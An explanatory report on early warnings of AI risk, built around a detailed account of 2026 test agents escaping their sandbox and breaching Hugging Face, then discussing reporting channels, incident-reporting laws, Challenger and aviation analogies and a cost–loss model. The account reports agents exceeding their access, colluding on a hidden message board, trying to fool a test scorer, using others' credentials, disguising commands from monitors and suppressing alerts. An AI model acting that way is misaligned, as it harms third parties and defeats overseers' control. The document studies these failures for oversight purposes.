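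OpenAI could learn only by searching real conversations that over a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. A few dozen emails could not have revealed that scale. But OpenAI first had to define the signs it was looking for, so this kind of search is much better at measuring a suspected harm than at discovering a new one. It works best when testers or users have already pointed to something odd.

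*Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports internal signs of misalignment when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad. The best behavioural tests began to detect it only at 50% or more. If others confirm this, developers could get a warning before a model produces alarming output, but they would still need to know what the internal change means. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that even measurements of behaviour can mislead. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

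A developer could compare these methods by planting a fault, much as Murray and colleagues did when they falsified three probabilities to check their reviewer. Staff could fine-tune a copy of a model on insecure code, give it to testers who don't know what has changed, and record which methods find the problem and how quickly. They should also include unaltered copies to see how often testers report a fault that isn't there.

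## What warnings came before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times in the previous seven weeks. Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. It gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can compare what staff knew with what they did.

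### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part.

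Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own attempts, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. By the end, the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

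### Signals and lead times

The lead times below run to 11 July, when agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did staff notice at the time? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to a shared internal server | Apparently not | 82 days |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently not | 60 days |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet against the rules | Yes, an internal team | 46 days |
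| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the network | Yes, on-call staff | 14 days |
| 4–5 July | The shared server crashes, and an alert follows | Yes, incident responders | 6 days |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Apparently not | 3 days |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and shares them | Apparently not | 19 hours |
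| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Yes | None (8 days late) |

Staff had enough time to act on a warning of 14 days, let alone one of 46. On 5 July, they opened an incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later.

### The sighting in May

The first message was a seemingly harmless note that an agent left on the shared server, asking other agents to upload a file it needed but couldn't reach. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and they gradually came to use the server as a message board.

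Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents on the internet without permission, the two behaviours that later made the breach possible. OpenAI didn't say in its report what the team thought of these behaviours, whom it told or whether anyone tried to stop them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the team thought the behaviour unimportant or reported it and got no response.

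One OpenAI team knew about the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents apparently still didn't in July, so the information probably never reached them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes the harsher view that OpenAI "knew in late May".

More seriously, the records from 26 May also show that agents had used Hugging Face users' already public credentials to set up projects on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach, and its report contains no sign that anyone noticed at the time. Still, agents were already using other people's accounts to act on another company's systems, so the risk had reached the third step of the scale, small incidents, more than six weeks before the large incident in July.

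### The alert on 27 June

The monitoring tool detected a scan of the kind intruders use to find ways into other machines. Responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and found that the agents were using the shared server as a message board and as a base for moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't give its reasons. It may have expected a hacking test to produce hacking, but the test asked agents to attack their assigned targets, not OpenAI's own network, and the agents should not have been able to communicate at all. Staff knew about both problems, so their main mistake was underestimating how serious these were.

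OpenAI staff also seem to have missed a third warning. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared server the evening before, but OpenAI's report mentions evidence of this only in the July investigation. If staff had paused the run and kept looking, they would probably have found that evidence eight days sooner.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. When OpenAI interrupted the agents in July, it repaired the server and restarted its tests within two days, and the agents got out again.

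### The repairs of 5 and 6 July

Heavy use by agents crashed the server late on 4 July. An investigation the next day uncovered the takeover, and staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes the agents had found. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

As a software repair, this was quick and competent. Staff seem to have inferred that closing the known routes would keep the agents inside. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

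The repair did not address the agents' tendency to try to get round restrictions, which training had sometimes rewarded. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when its agents could use the board and reach the internet. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat in that run, so it did not reveal a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have. OpenAI measured these trends only after the breach.

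By 5 July, staff had separately seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet, scan the network and take over a server. Each event could have had an innocent or purely technical explanation. Together, they indicated that a group of agents was cooperating to escape, but apparently nobody connected the observations. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

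The leaders didn't know the board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier, so someone failed to pass the information on. Even if the leaders had known, they would still have had to see why it mattered. METR found that agents working together reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that could teach the others something. Judging the danger by what one agent could do would therefore have underestimated it.

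### Undetected until 19 July

After 8 July, more evidence accumulated, but nobody read it. Agents sent over a thousand messages within hours of starting the new board. OpenAI had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they had mostly covered employees' use of coding agents, not research tests. A simple alarm for unusual activity on the shared server might have been enough, since heavy use had crashed it four days earlier.

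Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no protections. The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous. OpenAI says it takes all such concerns seriously.

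If their account is right, people with the power to act received this warning months before the breach. The executives judged the risk less important than the release date. The emails were about a gap in monitoring rather than anything an agent had done, which may have made them easier to dismiss.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted even the researchers running the test.

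The alert on 19 July concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the two attacks on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had found one of OpenAI's servers. Each company needed the other's records to be sure the attacks were connected.

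Staff also responded slowly to this alert. It came at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents had begun reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If this rule had applied on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

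The same rule would have changed the 27 June decision, assuming OpenAI had classed that alert as severe. The scan was real, so nobody could have called the alert a false positive, and staff would have had to pause the run even if they thought it harmless.

### OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A day would probably have been enough to stop the tests, given how quickly staff rebuilt the server on 5 July.

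The claim is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so success on the same incident is weak evidence of how well it would work on a new one. Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages in which an agent had successfully disguised the command it was running. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors read. But in early October, it reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

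No outsider has checked the claim or most of the earlier history. METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The May sighting, in particular, is known only from OpenAI's account. METR is now one of four organisations that can study OpenAI's models and safeguards, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists monitoring among the subjects of study.

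### The hindsight objection

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is a reasonable defence, because a timeline drawn up afterwards leaves out the signals that turned out to be harmless. The on-call staff in June saw one alert among an unknown number that the tests had set off that month. If 200 earlier scans had all been harmless, it would have been normal to let the next one continue.

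Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether there were 200 or two. The technical report doesn't give the number of similar alerts, or how many of them staff correctly dismissed. Other counts are only partly useful:

- OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks.
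- METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Both lists include only events that somebody considered bad enough to record. To test the objection properly, an investigator would also need the alerts that staff looked into and closed.

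Even if the Hugging Face breach was the only serious case, about one in 80 known losses of control was serious, which is a high rate for something staff might treat as routine. There may have been other serious cases. The complaint says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the breach. It's not clear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about this at the time.

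The public list of incidents has also kept growing. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Less than two weeks later, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the first disclosures under a new OpenAI policy. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed a near miss on 18 November in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. An investigator would need near misses like this, among other evidence, to work out how often a worrying sign leads to harm.

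The objection is strongest for 27 June, because scans are common in hacking tests. It is weaker for 26 May, because OpenAI had forbidden those agents to use the internet and they were using it anyway, which is a failure of containment in itself. It is weakest for 5 July, when responders had proof that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so staff had no precedent for an attack on another company. But it was enough to expect that agents which had repeatedly got round restrictions would try again once the tests resumed.

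California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. No court has ruled on these allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### How long other developers took

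Similar failures had occurred at other developers. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. DT Next also names Google, and says the models at all three companies had acted without their developers' knowledge.

Anthropic identified three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that in some such incidents, configuration errors had left the models a route to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. Such a case is harder to notice because the agent may be doing what the test asks, but to a real target. Axios, DT Next and TechRadar don't report when the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta happened or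 when the companies found them, so the time each took to discover can't be calculated.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity eight days after the breach began and disclosed its role after ten, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, 85 days after the first message.

That is close to the usual delay. By 30 October, Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, had listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The true median may be longer, because the list leaves out incidents that companies have not yet found or disclosed.

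These delays deprive other developers of warnings. If by mid-June another company had published a case of agents breaking out of a test, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had a precedent when the alert came on 27 June.

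## How does a warning reach someone who can act on it?

One OpenAI team knew in late May 2026 that agents were using an unauthorised message board, but the leaders who handled incidents apparently still didn't know in July. The people who can stop work at an AI company rarely monitor it themselves, so they depend on warnings from staff, who often can't stop it. A reliable warning process needs a report, a severity rating, a named person with the power to stop work, a deadline and a record of the answer.

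### From a researcher to a decision

If a researcher sees that an agent has broken a test's rules by reaching the internet, the researcher's report should state what the agent did, when, which rule it broke, and what nobody has checked yet, such as whether other agents have done the same. Managers find vague reports easy to overrule. According to OpenAI, this happened when testers said only that the flattering GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

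Somebody then has to rate the severity. The rating should reflect the worst result that is reasonably likely if the behaviour continues, because a problem caught early has done little or no damage yet. A company that rates reports by the damage so far will give most of its early warnings a low rating. Official scales can have the same weakness, since they tend to cover incidents that have already happened. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidance that sorts security incidents in generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity.

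The report next goes to a named person who can stop the test, with a deputy for nights and weekends. This person's launch date should not depend on the test. Developers' frameworks already name the people who decide whether to release a model, but those people meet to review evidence after it has been gathered. If an agent strays outside its limits during a test, someone has to be able to halt that test immediately, without calling a meeting.

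The deadline should come with a default, such as stopping the test if nobody has answered by noon. Without a default, the work continues if nobody answers, so a busy manager who doesn't open an email has in effect approved the risk. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts includes a default of this kind.

Whoever decides how to respond to a warning should record the decision and the reason. This matters most when the decision is to carry on, because the next person to see the same behaviour can check whether the reason still applies. OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue after the 27 June alert, and the company has not published their reasons.

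Each extra person on the route is another place where a warning can stop. If a report has to pass through four people, and each passes on 80% of the serious ones, only 41% arrive (0.8⁴). Adding a separate channel that delivers half of all serious reports would raise this to about 70%, if the two routes fail independently. In practice they often fail together, because a researcher who thinks an observation is trivial won't send it by either route.

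Some warnings change nothing even when they reach people with full power to act, as when two OpenAI employees reportedly told top executives that the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly. A pause definitely disrupts a known team this week, whereas the harm may never happen and may fall on strangers. A better reporting channel would not have changed that trade-off, but the executives might have thought harder about it if refusing had required a written record with a name and a reason.

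### Challenger and accepted deviations

The best-known study of an overruled warning concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching with the joints below 53°F (12°C), the coldest on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

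In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the launch decision back over several years. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight in 1981, they studied it, calculated that the joint still had a safety margin, and accepted it. Later damage looked like something they had already explained, and as shuttles kept returning safely, they accepted more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules, and their reviews produced a written justification for each step.

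The 24 safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed, because by the rule of three they are compatible with a disaster on as many as 12% of flights. In the discussion before the launch, participants compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings, where no pattern stood out. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder. An AI company that discards its records of harmless alerts could miss a pattern in the same way.

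Parts of this history carry over to AI companies. Each time an agent breaks a restriction without doing harm, staff have one more reason to tolerate the next breach. Release dates put pressure on staff, as launch dates did at NASA. The burden of proof can also shift, as it did for Thiokol's engineers, who normally had to prove a launch safe but felt they had to prove this one unsafe. On-call staff who need a strong reason to stop a test are in much the same position.

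Other parts of the shuttle case don't apply to AI. Shuttle engineers spent years studying one joint in a fairly stable design, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so a harmless record with one model is poor evidence about the next. Stopping an AI test is also much cheaper than postponing a shuttle flight, and staff can repeat the test thousands of times to see how often something goes wrong.

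The biggest difference may be in how people accepted the deviations. NASA and Thiokol repeatedly examined the damage and formally approved it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone examined what the team saw in May. If nobody did, a formal route for concerns would probably have helped a great deal. If staff reviewed the behaviour and decided it was normal for a hacking test, Vaughan's history suggests that a formal route could have merely recorded their decision.

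### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report anything they consider unsafe, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because NASA has no power to punish anyone in aviation.

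NASA removes names and other identifying details from a report before sharing it, and the aviation regulator has agreed not to use reports as evidence against the people who file them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation from someone else. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

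Analysts with long experience as pilots or controllers read the reports, and can call the person who filed one for more detail before they delete the name. If they find a hazard, they alert the regulator or the company that can fix it. They also publish the anonymous reports in a public, searchable database. The reports can show that a problem exists and what it looked like to the people who were there, but not how often it happens, because reporting is voluntary.

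AI has public lists of incidents but nothing equivalent to this. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use. They proposed that developers report near misses as well as incidents to governments, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed reports would receive other developers' reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that older industries also benefit because investigators use the records to study single cases and look for patterns across many.

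Aviation's exchange of immunity for reports would need changes to work in AI. Removing a pilot's name hides the pilot fairly well because airlines produce thousands of reports. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and perhaps a dozen people might know about a particular failure, so a colleague could often guess who had reported it. Immunity would also be a weaker incentive for AI researchers. Pilots report partly to protect their own licences, but AI researchers have no licence to lose and usually report a model's behaviour rather than their own, so they mainly need protection from their employer.

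### Logging misbehaviour at AI companies

After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The investigators would establish what the agents did, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

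This would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

Unlike aviation's system, METR's proposal is designed for agents whose explanations of their own behaviour may be wrong or deliberately misleading. A pilot can explain why they misread an instrument, but with an agent, investigators have to reproduce the behaviour and test possible causes. However, the plan relies on someone at the company having noticed and logged the incident, and it gives little attention to cases where a junior researcher's manager would rather not log it.

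Many governments seem better equipped to spot signs of AI risk than to pass on warnings about them. In a November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring signs of risk, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven for sharing warnings and cases across borders. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it could have missed confidential schemes.

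### What the law requires

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use almost the same definitions and apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's AI Act has its own definitions, and the voluntary code of practice adds deadlines.

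| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| **What developers must report** | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| **How fast** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after they have reason to believe one has happened | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
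| **To whom** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Who is protected** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents | Nobody under the Act itself | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of the Act |

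In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's employee protections are the most specific. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

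A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. It has to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This is useful for a slow problem, such as a company that keeps neglecting its monitoring, but it would have been too slow for the team that saw agents on the internet in May 2026. They had 46 days before the breach, enough for one monthly update, and the directors might not have seen the report until afterwards.

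The protection covers few people. A researcher who trains models and notices something odd may not qualify, because the job may carry no formal responsibility for safety incidents. Employees who don't qualify can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous test may be legal. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, legislators also removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

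New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts had included. The lack of whistleblower protections matters less than it seems to, because New York's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law covers more people than SB 53 does, although they normally have to try to raise the matter with their employer first.

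The EU protects the widest range of people. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and in November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports. Under the directive, the authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and EU protection may be of little use to someone fired in San Francisco.

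### What falls below the limit

In California and New York, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined above, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
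- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth definition can be met before anyone is hurt, so only it could produce an early warning. It is also the hardest to apply. The agents that reached the internet in May 2026 broke a rule, but it isn't clear that they deceived anyone. Even the Hugging Face breach might not qualify. It caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Some agents did disguise their commands, which could meet the fourth definition, but lawyers could disagree about whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

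The European code sets a lower threshold for reporting cyber incidents. Zhang and colleagues report a deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They add that a developer admits no wrongdoing by reporting, which removes one reason not to report. The Hugging Face breach seems more likely to be reportable under this code. But the Act applies to models that a company has placed on the European market, and the research model that caused most of the damage was never meant for release.

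None of the three laws clearly requires developers to report near misses, such as an agent writing a program to steal email but never running it. The American laws come closest to early warning with a separate requirement that large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, usually every three months. A worrying test result could reach the government this way before anything went wrong, if the company considered it serious enough to include.

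Under California's law, a covered employee can therefore report a danger before any incident has happened, while the company's 15 days to report start only when it discovers one. If the Hugging Face breach had counted as an incident, and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when staff connected the two attacks, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July. Both dates fall after the harm, so these reports can only help to prevent later incidents.

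Incident reports may also fail to reach the people who could prevent harm. California exempts the reports from its public records law and lets officials share them with other government bodies, but it has no provision for alerting other developers. The state will publish anonymous summaries once a year from January 2027, and New York will start a year later. An incident in February 2027 might first appear in California's summary of January 2028, whereas United's warning about the ridge was needed within six weeks.

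New York could close these gaps more easily. Its new office can make rules, and the RAISE Act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements. The office might be able to ask for reports of near misses without a new law, although developers would probably challenge a broad demand in court.

### Warnings in public

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who publicly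 disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

SB 53, which became law 15 months later, meets some of these requests. It protects reports about dangers even when no law has been broken, and it requires an anonymous channel, though only to the company itself. It doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. Legislators had a reason for this, since details of a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. But if an employee's company and government have both ignored a warning, SB 53 protects no other way of raising it.

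A second open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach. Its title refers to the speed of AI development, a broader subject than employees' right to speak. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, titled an essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The similar wording doesn't prove that the letter changed his mind, and the breach, which happened between the two, could also have influenced him.

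Open letters are useful for showing that many insiders share a worry, but less useful for describing the exact danger. Employees who sign one usually can't reveal the test result or incident behind their concern, so outsiders have to judge the warning by who signed it. A letter can put pressure on a company or a legislature over months, but nobody could have used one to warn Hugging Face to replace its credentials.

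### Outside reviewers and their independence

Outside reviewers can examine confidential evidence without working for the company. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR reviewed the new version too. A correction was also expected after METR objected to the staff survey on the same model. METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, which gave readers some idea of whether the company had hidden anything important.

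In a review like this, the company chooses the evidence and makes the argument, and outside reviewers look for faults in the argument. They can find a weak inference more easily than a missing fact, because they can't ask why the report leaves out an odd observation they never heard about.

METR had more freedom in its study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any of these companies could have withdrawn at any point for any reason, and they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval. It disclosed that they had removed some interesting supporting details, but it marked redactions in the text only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions about risk.

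The right to withdraw can work as a veto, and it can mislead readers even if nobody alters the text. Suppose reviewers examine ten companies and find serious problems at three, and two of those three withdraw. The public then sees one bad result in eight, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 30%. Publishing the names of companies that withdraw would reduce this problem, but it would make some companies less willing to join.

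The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had tighter limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, whereas METR thinks a full investigation could need weeks or months. According to Redwood Research's summary, OpenAI had limited the scope to a single week. The investigators stated that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is valuable, but it doesn't cover the earlier weeks, when somebody could have stopped the tests.

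An outside review can also be available but go unused. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, could have requested one for the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. That report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before its publication, and in that month staff could have found a new problem that neither readers nor a reviewer would see.

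In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see problems as they develop, which a reviewer of a finished report can't do. They would have a much better chance of hearing about something like the May sighting if they can talk to staff without a manager present and choose what to examine. They also need permission to publish, or at least to tell a regulator, when the company disagrees with them.

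The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can by law demand records and testimony, and it publishes its findings even if the airline objects. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no outside evaluator similar powers. The European AI Office comes closest, since the AI Act lets it demand documents from a developer and either evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

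## How many false alarms are worth accepting?

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much a developer gives up by acting on a warning and how much harm the action would prevent. Finding one dangerous fault may be well worth a hundred days spent checking harmless oddities, but it probably isn't worth cancelling a hundred harmless products.

### The decision rule

Suppose a warning has a probability *p* of being right. Acting on it costs *C* and, if the warning is right, prevents a loss of *L*. Someone who always acts pays *C* every time. Someone who never acts loses *L* in a fraction *p* of cases, or *p* × *L* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means

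*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Meteorologists call this the cost–loss model and use it for decisions such as whether to salt a road before a possible frost. *L* includes only the harm that the action would prevent, so if a safeguard would stop half of all attacks, *L* is half of the total damage. At the threshold, there are *L* ÷ *C* − 1 false alarms for each real one, which is the most a developer should accept.

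For example, suppose staff suspect that a new model has a fault that would cause $1 billion of damage after release. They could test the model for another week. If the fault exists, the tests have a 50% chance of finding it, and staff could then fix it cheaply. Or the company could shelve the model. All the figures are invented.

| | Another week of tests | Shelving the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 million | $500 million |
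| Average loss prevented if the fault is real | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Worth doing if the probability is above | 0.4% | 50% |
| False alarms worth accepting for each real one | 249 | 1 |

If staff put the chance of a fault at 5%, they should test for another week but not shelve the model.

The option of cheap tests also weakens the case for shelving immediately. At a probability of 60%, shelving would save $100 million on average, but another week of tests would save $298 million. If the tests found nothing, the probability would fall to 43%, which is too low to justify shelving but high enough to justify more tests. This reasoning holds only if the harm can't happen during the tests.

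The rule includes everyone's losses, but a company may consider only its own. If it expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, shelving the model would save it $100 million and cost it $500 million, so it would release the model even if it were certain of the harm.

### Reversible steps

A false alarm costs less when the response is temporary, because staff can end it as soon as they learn the warning was false. If a pause costs $10 million a day and staff need three days to check the warning, a false alarm costs $30 million. If the pause would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 3% chance of being true.

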